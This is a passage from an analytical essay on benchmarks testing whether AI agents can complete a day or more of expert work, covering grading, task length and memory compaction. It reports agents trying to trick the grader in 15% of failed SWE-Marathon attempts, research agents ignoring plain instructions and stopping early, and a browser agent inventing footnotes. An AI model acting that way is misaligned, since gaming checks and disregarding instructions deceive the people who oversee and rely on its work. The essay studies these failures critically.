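Errors by the judge make a strict score even harder to interpret. Vidgen and colleagues compared their AI judge with human experts and found that it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an agent had met. If a judge made independent errors at that rate, about 93% of perfect deliverables would still pass a rubric with four criteria, but only about 34% would pass one with 55.7. To pass 95% of them on the longer rubric, the judge would have to assess about 99.9% of the criteria correctly.

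DAYJOB's judge may well be more accurate than that. It is a stronger model, and it can open the source files and redo the calculations, which the judge in APEX-Agents can't. But Finley and colleagues don't compare it with human graders, so the size of the effect is unknown. A Claude judge may also favour Claude's work. The results don't suggest a large bias, since Claude Sonnet 5 passed none of the healthcare attempts, while Grok 4.7 tied with Claude Opus 5.

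The estimated hours are probably somewhat too high. In the APEX-Agents exercise, the task writers estimated an average of 1.70 hours, and the experts needed 1.37. If DAYJOB's estimates were too high by the same factor, the averages would fall from 13.6 to about 11 hours in healthcare and from 16.6 to about 13.4 in finance. Both would still be longer than a working day. But nobody has timed a professional on these tasks, and estimates may be less accurate for long tasks than for short ones.

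Several of the companies behind these tests also have a commercial interest in the results. Surge AI, which employs Finley and colleagues, has supplied Anthropic with human feedback for training Claude, and it advertises how much other models improve after training on its data. Snorkel AI, which helps fund Agents' Last Exam, is a data company, and Mercor recruits experts for AI work through its marketplace. A company that sells training data benefits from a test that shows how much models still have to learn. This is a reason to pay attention to how the makers choose their tasks, though it doesn't make the tests wrong. Surge AI has published most of DAYJOB's tasks and the software to run them, so others can check its results.

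The APEX-Agents task writers could test their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then revise them to make them harder. Such tasks are good for finding weaknesses, but they are probably harder for AI than an ordinary sample of the same work. This process may also have affected the ranking. At launch, those three models scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, behind the two leaders, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the writers hadn't used. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and could be expected to do better anyway, but it is odd that Gemini 3 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro, scored more than five points higher.

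## How do systems do on real jobs?

Test designers can avoid building tasks around the weaknesses of particular models by using work that somebody needed anyway. Epoch AI used jobs its own staff do, and the Remote Labor Index used projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of those freelance projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026.

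### Jobs at a research organisation

Besides the article, which Ho would rather have rewritten, his February 2026 trial included two other tasks. In one, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy an Epoch AI website where visitors can change more than forty settings of an economic model and see how AI automation might affect growth. Claude Code had the academic paper and the original site to work from. The copy worked as a website, but it had no way to compare different settings, and many of its forecasts were far from the original's, which someone who saw only the copy would have had little reason to suspect.

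The other task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's own site, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, failed to copy the whole text at once and resorted to copying it block by block. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and made up the others. At one point the cursor hovered over the publish button, and a click would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

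Models have since become much better at operating a screen, at least in games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Ho's trouble with copying and pasting may well be out of date, although winning most runs of a game doesn't show that a model can publish an article without a mistake.

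Epoch's larger test followed in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help, whereas a new employee could ask a colleague what a request meant.

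Staff graded the results by hand. The leading models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues point out that the criteria a model meets may be the easier ones. In research design, for example, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The average therefore doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to taking over the work. A plan that meets 13 of 20 criteria is close to worthless if the other seven concern whether the experiment can answer its question.

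Astra's misread pilot experiment shows how one missed check can spoil a piece of work. A low token budget left 22% of runs without an answer. Suppose the models it was testing would have answered 80% of the questions correctly with enough room. If the limit cut off easy and hard questions equally often, and empty answers counted as wrong, the recorded accuracy would be 0.78 × 0.80, or about 62%. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. To find and fix it, a researcher would have to open some of the empty answers, notice that they had hit the limit, raise it and run the experiment again.

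Fable 5.1 struggled with taste in graphic design. It received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph cluttered with information, whereas Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request. A person can see the difference at a glance, but it would be hard to write a rule for it in advance. In general, the strongest models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on work that required judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

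Removing tasks that models have mastered, as Epoch did with the basic chart, keeps the test informative but also keeps the average lower. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task with a full score, and all tasks counted equally, an average of 65% would have been 68%. More importantly, Epoch could have handed over one of the twelve tasks, instead of none. Fable 5.1 may be less than 95% reliable even on that task, but someone can check a basic chart in a minute, so the model's mistakes would do little harm.

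Epoch AI published the second round on 17 November, and even the two models that score highest on its general index of AI capabilities fell short. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch both chose and graded them. There was also only one attempt per task, so the results don't show whether a model that fell short on a task would sometimes get it right.

### Paid freelance projects

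The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects come from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder. They include video editing, architecture, jewellery design, data analysis and game development. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. Scale Labs gives the median human time as 11.5 hours, or about a day and a half of work.

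An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then use a three-point scale to compare the result with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as highly as the professional's.

The evaluators consider whether a client would accept and pay for the work. In Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI says that an agent can, for example, produce an attractive window design, but nobody will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong.

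Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for experts in GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects without looking at them would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators can recognise the few good deliverables. Still, The Decoder reports that AI judges were far too generous, which is a reason to prefer human evaluators.

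The table shows how the best results have changed. Its project counts are calculated from the automation rate, assuming that rate covers all 240 projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 | by June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | July 2026 |
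| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | July 2026 |

In June 2026, when the best rate was still 4.17%, Sehwag said of future progress, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump." Within weeks, Fable 5 had nearly quadrupled that rate. Some of the increase may be due to the stronger harness, the software around the model, that the Center for AI Safety used to test the three newer models. The sample is also small. If the projects are a random sample of such work, the margin of error on Fable 5's rate is about plus or minus five percentage points, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects and would have been 14.6% if it had failed all the others. None of this is enough to explain a rise from six projects to 38.

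The automation rate of 15.8% is an average across projects, so the share a freelancer could hand over may depend on their field. At launch, the successes were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and collecting data. A freelancer who makes logos might therefore face strong competition from an agent while an architect faces almost none. Sehwag says evaluators sometimes preferred the AI's version in image work, and she thinks this is partly because image quality is a matter of taste.

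Many of the failures at launch were more basic than a lack of polish. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% were due to work below a professional standard and another 35.7% to incomplete or malformed deliverables. A client can spot a missing file immediately, but slightly wrong measurements in a building plan could cost far more because they might go unnoticed until construction starts.

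GPT-5.5's scores of 6.3% on the freelance projects and 84.9% on GDPval are hard to reconcile, since both tests measure whether the AI's deliverable matches a paid professional's. The freelance projects are longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with five for GDPval's public tasks, but length can't be the main reason for the gap. If success fell with task length along a logistic curve as steep as the one implied by METR's time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview, the extra length would lower an 85% success rate only to about 74%.

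The kind of work probably matters much more. GDPval's tasks often end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a language model can produce by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects end in a video, a 3D model or a playable game. An agent has to watch the video or rotate the 3D model to check its work, and a professional would use specialist software that GDPval mostly leaves out. A lawyer or an accountant would learn more from GDPval, and an animator more from the Remote Labor Index.

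A high automation rate wouldn't show that agents can do whole jobs either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but not to fully automate a profession. By the time a freelance project enters the Remote Labor Index, somebody has found the client, agreed what to make and collected the files. Freelancers do much of that themselves, and they usually also handle changes the client asks for later.

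### Who decides whether code is good enough?

Software is easier to grade than architecture, because a developer can write tests that run a program and check its output. But someone also has to look after the program for years. In many projects this is a maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. A maintainer may reject a change that passes every test if it is hard to read or repeats something the program already does.

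*Benchmarking real work*, a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation for METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge the work as a whole. Tasks that a computer can score are convenient for benchmark designers, but AI developers can also train models on similar tasks by rewarding higher scores. Benchmarks therefore contain too many of the tasks that training has made models unusually good at, and they overstate what models can do on other work.

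The post's evidence for this, which it describes as anecdotal, is that models seem to do worse when people grade the work by hand. That could also be because the graders are strict. Still, the argument fits Epoch's results, where models were strongest on coding and data analysis and weakest on design and research plans. The post suggests asking maintainers whether they would accept an agent's change. A software company would want to use this standard, but it takes up the time of the people who know the code best.

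### What OpenAI reports about its own research

AI companies can observe their agents doing real work every day, but outsiders can't check the figures they publish. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the automated AI research intern he had been hoping for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines such an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

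The definition requires tasks longer than an eight-hour day but allows human direction, which a system doing an expert's day of work unaided would not have. Counting only unaided successes would change the results a lot. Help Net Security reported in September that a person had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's October figure of 35% for tasks of this length counts only unaided successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The average therefore depends a good deal on the mix of tasks. If a team moved from building tools to writing up results, its agents' success rate would rise even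 with the same agents.

OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and at the 90th percentile it reached $23,000. Testing an experimental tool now takes a day instead of several. But high spending doesn't show that the work is good, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, suggests that researchers can rely on agents only for short tasks.

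Some early users outside the company are more enthusiastic. Latent Space, which had early access to Astra and used over 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, considers it a fully capable AI engineer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval and concludes that it can't. These views are compatible because an engineer can do excellent work on a problem someone else chose, while research also requires choosing the problem.

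### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

The experiment with unpublished machine-learning papers, which researchers from Princeton and several other institutions published in July 2026, tested agents on this kind of open-ended work. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team call the method a shadow evaluation because an agent works on the same question as a group of human researchers without seeing their findings. Because the human papers were unpublished, the agent could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

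The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models, separate computing credits, a Linux machine and open access to the web. The original authors, acting as conference reviewers, gave one paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". A separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra checked whether the findings depended on the model.

R&D World reports that, without help, the agents read the literature, set up machines with graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. The reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, to conclusions that the evidence didn't support, and to the writing. One reviewer, David Africa, found the text "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that he couldn't tell what the agent had done.

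To find out what went wrong, the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and didn't fundamentally change their approach after that. A human researcher might also abandon an idea after one bad result, but five days would normally be enough time to notice that the test was poor.

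The agents had plenty of warning that their papers weren't good enough. They were told to have AI tools review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own reviewing program never recommended acceptance and mostly returned a "weak reject". The agents responded largely by adding caveats to their existing findings. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

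The agents didn't run out of resources either. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, despite encouragement to use the budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. They also ignored plain instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. A lack of research talent doesn't explain these lapses, since any careful assistant could have followed those instructions.

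Two papers are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and after working on the same question for months, they may have preferred their own approach. Conferences also reject many papers by human researchers, so a rejection alone wouldn't show that the work was below an expert's level. The scores of 1 and 2 are stronger evidence of that. So are the logs, because a reviewer's bias can't explain why an agent stopped early with most of its money unspent.

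## Do models gain as much from extra hours as experts do?

One of the two agents that wrote machine-learning papers stopped with seven hours left. People usually produce better work when they have more time, and METR's RE-Bench (November 2024) was an early test of whether agents do too. METR gave experts and agents the same machine-learning research tasks, and the experts worked in eight-hour sessions.

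RE-Bench has seven tasks. In each one, the expert or agent gets a starting solution and tries to improve a number, such as a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) or the time a program takes to run. The seven numbers are in different units, so METR converts each result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the result is as good as a strong reference solution. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at the start and the reference version takes 40. An expert who gets it down to 55 seconds has saved 45 of the 60 seconds that the reference version saves, and scores 0.75. A version that takes 25 seconds would score 1.25.

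The best agents of late 2024 scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts overtook them when given more time. According to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, the agents levelled off after about two hours while the experts kept improving.

Those agents are long out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists newer results, taken from run logs that METR has released. Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 97%, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45% and xAI's Grok 4 44%. But these rates measure how often a model's runs reached a threshold, not how high it scored or whether it was still improving at the end, so we can't tell from them whether experts still have an advantage at longer time budgets.

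### One long run or several short ones

An agent with an eight-hour budget could make one eight-hour run, or make four two-hour runs and submit the best. Four agents could also work side by side for two hours. The total running time is the same in each case, but only the single run requires an agent to keep one piece of work going all day.

Separate runs can make an agent look as if it benefits from extra hours when it doesn't. Suppose that each two-hour run ends with a score anywhere between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and that no run learns anything from another. The expected score of the best of k runs is then:

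expected best score = k / (k + 1)

One run scores 0.5 on average. The best of four runs, which take eight hours, averages 0.8, and the best of sixteen, which take 32 hours, averages 0.94. A chart of score against time would rise steadily even though later runs were no better on average than earlier ones. If the agent could not tell which run was best, it would have to pick one at random, and its expected score would stay at 0.5 however many hours it used.

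Repeated attempts therefore help more when the agent can check its score. This is largely fair on RE-Bench, because the experts could see their scores too. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* accepts the best of several runs for this reason. It also limits spending on the AI's computing power to what a person would be paid for the same work, which prevents someone from winning with a million attempts.

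The comparison may be fair, but by METR's convention, four fresh starts are a two-hour task done four times, not a day of sustained work. An expert who starts again after two hours remembers what went wrong, which improves the second version. Agents seem to be worse at this. Mantell and Stewart report that EBR-bench, an Epoch AI test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, suggests that AI struggles to learn from experience.

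Like APEX-Agents, FrontierSWE v2 separates a lucky attempt from dependable work. It gives agents up to 20 hours for each of 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the headline score is the average of five runs, and the leaderboard also lists the best and the worst. Getting the best score could take 100 hours of running time across the five runs.

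Agents that work in parallel can build on each other's work if they share what they find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A group of Claude agents that designed their own experiments and shared their findings with each other closed 97% of the gap.

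But the agents used a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long, so the budgets weren't equal. The improvement also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people chose the problem and how to score it. Still, an employer who wanted the result wouldn't care how many agents produced it, and the agents could build on each other's results, which makes their work more like a research team's project than a series of independent attempts.

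### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives every new model the same optimisation task. The model receives code for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original correctness checks. It can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

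This is strong evidence that a model can beat an expert's day of work on this kind of task. The size of its lead depends on the starting code, because inefficient code leaves more room for improvement. Anthropic warns against expecting the same speed-up in real training, and considers the comparison with the researcher and the earlier model more informative than the size of the speed-up.

The model's 52-fold improvement also can't be converted into human days by assuming that the researcher would make a fourfold gain every day and reach 64-fold in about three. People usually find the easiest improvements first, so the next fourfold gain could take weeks or be out of reach. Anthropic doesn't report how the model's result grew with running time either. The test shows that Mythos Preview gets much further than a person does in a day, but not whether it gains more from each extra hour.

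### Projects that would take an expert weeks

Agents do much worse on large software projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 20 jobs, including building a spreadsheet program, writing a compiler for the C programming language, and rewriting Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, in the language Rust. Each job would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The agents get two to ten hours and are not told the limit.

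For most jobs, the agent can run a set of visible tests any number of times. Stricter hidden tests decide the result, and the finished program usually has to pass all of them. The Kubernetes job, for example, requires at least 3,000 passing tests and no failures. A person has written a reference solution for every job, so each one can be passed.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each job, for a total of 1,300 attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. No combination passed 30% of its attempts. In a conference talk about the benchmark, Desai (2026) reported that the best pass rate so far was 26%. The models tested were from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

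The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens. Most of the rest came from the harness resending the run's earlier history with each request. A high token count therefore shows that an agent kept going for a long time, but not that it produced a lot.

Longer attempts weren't more successful. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each job by tokens used, 11.3% of the lowest fifth passed, compared with 8.3% of the highest fifth. This doesn't mean extra time does harm. Failures would tend to be longer anyway, because an agent can stop once it has finished but keeps using tokens while it is stuck.

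But agents wasted some of the extra time. One took the same action 877 times in a row. With Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the pass rate was 41.9% for attempts with the shortest streaks of identical actions and 3.2% for those with the longest. An expert can get stuck too, but would surely notice sooner.

Desai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 526 failed attempts from ten of the jobs. The agent submitted code that didn't work in 42% of them, ran out of time in 31%, and tried to trick the grader in 15%. It stopped too soon in 8% and relied on inadequate checks of its own in 4%. Nobody compared GPT-5.5's labels with another judge's, so the exact shares are uncertain.

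Some of these failures came very close to passing. Near the end of its time, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler that passed 778 of the 780 visible tests. In another job, the same model ran more than 34,000 of its own tests without a failure, but those tests did not reveal that its software accepted invalid programs, which the official tests required it to reject.

### Still working when the time runs out

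All-or-nothing scoring gives the nearly finished compiler the same score as an empty folder. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit. Its 46 tasks cover nine areas, including scientific computing, software and interactive games, and the agent works entirely through a terminal. In many tasks, it has to repair a project that the researchers deliberately broke, such as a program that detects flooding in satellite images.

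Each task consists of several subtasks. If subtask k has a weight w_k and the agent scores r_k on it, between 0 and 1, its total score is:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

An agent that scores 1, 1, 0.6 and 0 on four equally weighted subtasks gets 0.65. Li and colleagues count a score of at least 0.95 as a pass. The table shows some of the 17 models they tested, with one run per task.

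| Model | Tasks passed, out of 46 | Pass rate | Average time per task | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 28.3% | 75 min | 8.9 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 15.2% | 71 min | 4.3 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 15.2% | 73 min | 4.2 million |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 6.5% | 90 min | 20.2 million |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 3 | 6.5% | 85 min | 8.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 6.5% | 84 min | 14.5 million |
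| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.2% | 79 min | 10.9 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0% | 70 min | 16.0 million |

Even Grok 4.5 got a perfect score on only 19.6% of the tasks, although its average score was 0.51. The list omits GPT-6 Astra and all Claude models, so it isn't a ranking of the best systems of late 2026. Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks' difficulty by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on them, which may have disadvantaged that model.

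The time limit was 90 minutes, and 79% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the agent ran out of time. The agents were usually far from finishing, as the models' average scores on these runs were only between 0.10 and 0.35. If it kept earning credit at the same pace, an agent that had scored 0.35 would need more than four hours in total to finish, and one that had scored 0.10 would need 15 hours. They would need even longer if the later subtasks are harder, which may well be the case.

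Other agents stopped on their own with time left, which happened in 19% of the unsuccessful runs. Fourteen of these runs had scored at least 0.75. On one task, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87. They had fixed the obvious faults and apparently didn't look for the ones that the visible checks missed.

Neither SWE-Marathon nor Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench compares different time limits for the same task, so we can't tell from them how much an extra hour helps. Finding out would be expensive, because someone would have to repeat RE-Bench's comparison using current models, running each agent for, say, two, eight and 32 hours on the same tasks and paying experts to do the same.

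### What a measurable goal contributes

Anthropic's optimisation task and SWE-Marathon both let an agent run tests and try again, but their results are very different. A measurable goal alone is evidently not enough for models to gain from extra hours.

One difference is that Anthropic supplies code that already works. In a SWE-Marathon task on robot-control software, by contrast, the agent had to move an AI model from JAX to PyTorch, two machine-learning libraries, and then make it faster. In a series of trials, GPT-5.5's best version cut the time per prediction from 65.88 to 6.08 milliseconds, a 10.8-fold speed-up. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in all ten of its trials, usually because it never completed a compatible PyTorch version. It couldn't get credit for speed without a program that gave the right answers.

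It also matters whether small improvements count. When the goal is speed, an agent can keep each change that helps and undo each one that doesn't, so it has something useful to submit whenever it stops. In most SWE-Marathon jobs, a program that is 99% complete gets no credit. Two are optimisation problems, but the result must still meet a minimum standard. Desai and colleagues count at least 58 failed attempts at each, so having a single number to improve doesn't guarantee success if the target is far enough away.

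Extra hours help only if the agent can measure what the customer wants and find out what is still wrong. Running time on a fixed program is easy to measure, but a visible test suite covers only part of what a compiler should do. An agent that works until those tests pass may therefore stop too early.

People can provide such a goal in ordinary work too. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error in the company's software by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The engineer had chosen a clear measure of success, the number of errors.

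Four years contain roughly 900 working days, so each fix would have taken a person a little over a day. If the fixes were mostly independent, the work was closer to 800 one-day tasks than to one four-year task. That would still be an impressive number of day-long tasks, but the estimate comes from one employee of the company that makes the model, and an engineer oversaw the work throughout.

Without a number to improve, an agent has to judge which direction is promising. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour that didn't help. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions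 only about 20% of the time.

This may help to explain why the two agents with six days to write a paper gained so little from that time. Their AI reviewers kept giving verdicts such as "weak reject", which served as a kind of score. But a verdict on a whole paper doesn't show which experiment to run next, and each new experiment could take hours. A programmer trying to speed up code, by contrast, can time each change and know within minutes whether it helped.

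## How does a system keep track of a full day's work?

An agent that works for hours needs to use what it found earlier, and the record of a long run quickly becomes very large. Finley and colleagues report that in DAYJOB, Claude Opus 5.5 processes 9.8 million tokens per healthcare attempt and 17.8 million per finance attempt. As in SWE-Marathon, most of these tokens are the history of the run, which the harness resends with every request because the model retains nothing between requests.

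The context window limits something different, which is how much text fits into a single request. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. After 100 turns the history is 200,000 tokens long, and that is all the window has to hold. But the model has read 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and so on, which adds up to:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

A run of 200 turns would have a history twice as long but would process about four times as many tokens.

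Processing repeated text takes fairly little computation, because the company that runs the model can store its work on the text and reuse it when the same text comes back. This cached input makes up 94% of Opus 5.5's tokens in healthcare and 95% in finance. The remaining tokens, including everything the model writes, come to about 590,000 per attempt in healthcare and 890,000 in finance. A context window of 200,000 tokens can't hold that many, so some text has to be removed from the window during a long run.

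### When the history gets too long

A DAYJOB attempt starts with a history containing only the harness's standard instructions and the request. Whenever the agent opens a file or runs a program, the harness adds the action and its result to the history. Once the history exceeds 240 events or the model's input limit, the harness has the same model summarise the older events and replaces them with the summary, a process called compaction.

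If each action and each result counts as one event, the first compaction comes after about 120 actions. An agent that took one action in each of its 1,000 turns would go through at least eight compactions.

Compaction removes the file text an agent has read, along with its earlier reasoning, from its context, but leaves the files on its computer unchanged. The agent can open a file again, but it needs a reason to.

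The DAYJOB task about a new client's fund, in which someone entered a share price in South African cents as rand, shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that early in the run an agent looks at the screenshots and notices that the price of one company, Nerovexa, is in cents. It moves on to the bonds, planning to come back to this later. Then the history reaches its limit, and the model writes in its summary that the share prices match the typed table. The digits do match, but the summary leaves out that the Nerovexa price is in cents. When the agent later values the position, it treats the price as rand and gets a figure a hundred times too large. The screenshot is still in the folder, but the agent doesn't look at it again because the summary implies that the price has already been checked.

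This example is invented. Finley and colleagues don't report a failure with this cause, and an agent might finish a task with only 13 files before any compaction. But compaction can still lose needed details, because the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will require. Repeated compaction makes a loss more likely. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has only a 66% chance of surviving eight summaries (0.95⁸).

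### Notes, files and subagents

An agent can write its findings to a file as it works, so that compaction can't remove them. A note that the Nerovexa price is in cents would have prevented the error above. But the agent has to realise at the time that a finding is worth writing down, and it has to reread its notes later.

Another method is to save the original documents and the full log of the run, and let the agent search them. This preserves every detail, but the agent has to search for the right thing. For example, it won't look up the currency if it has lost the detail about the cents.

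The main agent can also hand part of the job to a subagent, which has its own context window. A subagent could study all the price screenshots and send back half a page, so the main agent's history would grow by half a page instead of ten images. But that half page is also a summary, and the subagent may leave something out because it hasn't been given the requirements for the rest of the job.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from Seed, a research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, provides evidence on how well such methods work. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, professional work, mathematical proofs and games. Experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each task, and agents get at least 12 hours. An agent can test its work any number of times. It can also submit the work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback.

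On 42 of these tasks, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 with a context window of 200,000 tokens and with one of a million. Both versions could keep files and use compaction. The larger window led by 5.8 points out of 100 after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve, so files and compaction didn't fully make up for a smaller window. But the gap shrank slightly during the run, and one would expect it to grow if the agent with the smaller window had kept losing important information.

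Both versions had the same tools, so the experiment can't show whether notes, searchable files or subagents work best. The main evidence for dividing up work is still Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents that shared their findings.

### Small errors over many steps

Even an agent that has all the right information in front of it can make a mistake in using it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how such mistakes limit the length of a run. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps H that it can complete with an overall success rate s is:

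H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the constant-failure model again, with steps in place of minutes. It assumes that accuracy never changes during the run and that the AI system never repairs a mistake.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the run of steps the model can complete without an error ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is why progress can seem to slow on short tests while models can complete longer and longer tasks.

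To test whether accuracy stays constant, researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. The models had to answer without first working through the problem in writing.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake, so accuracy must have fallen during the runs.

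This could have happened because the history was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. They counted an addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so that an old error wouldn't count twice.

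Both causes mattered. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

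Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely avoided the problem. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The models also didn't refer back to their old answers when working out new ones.

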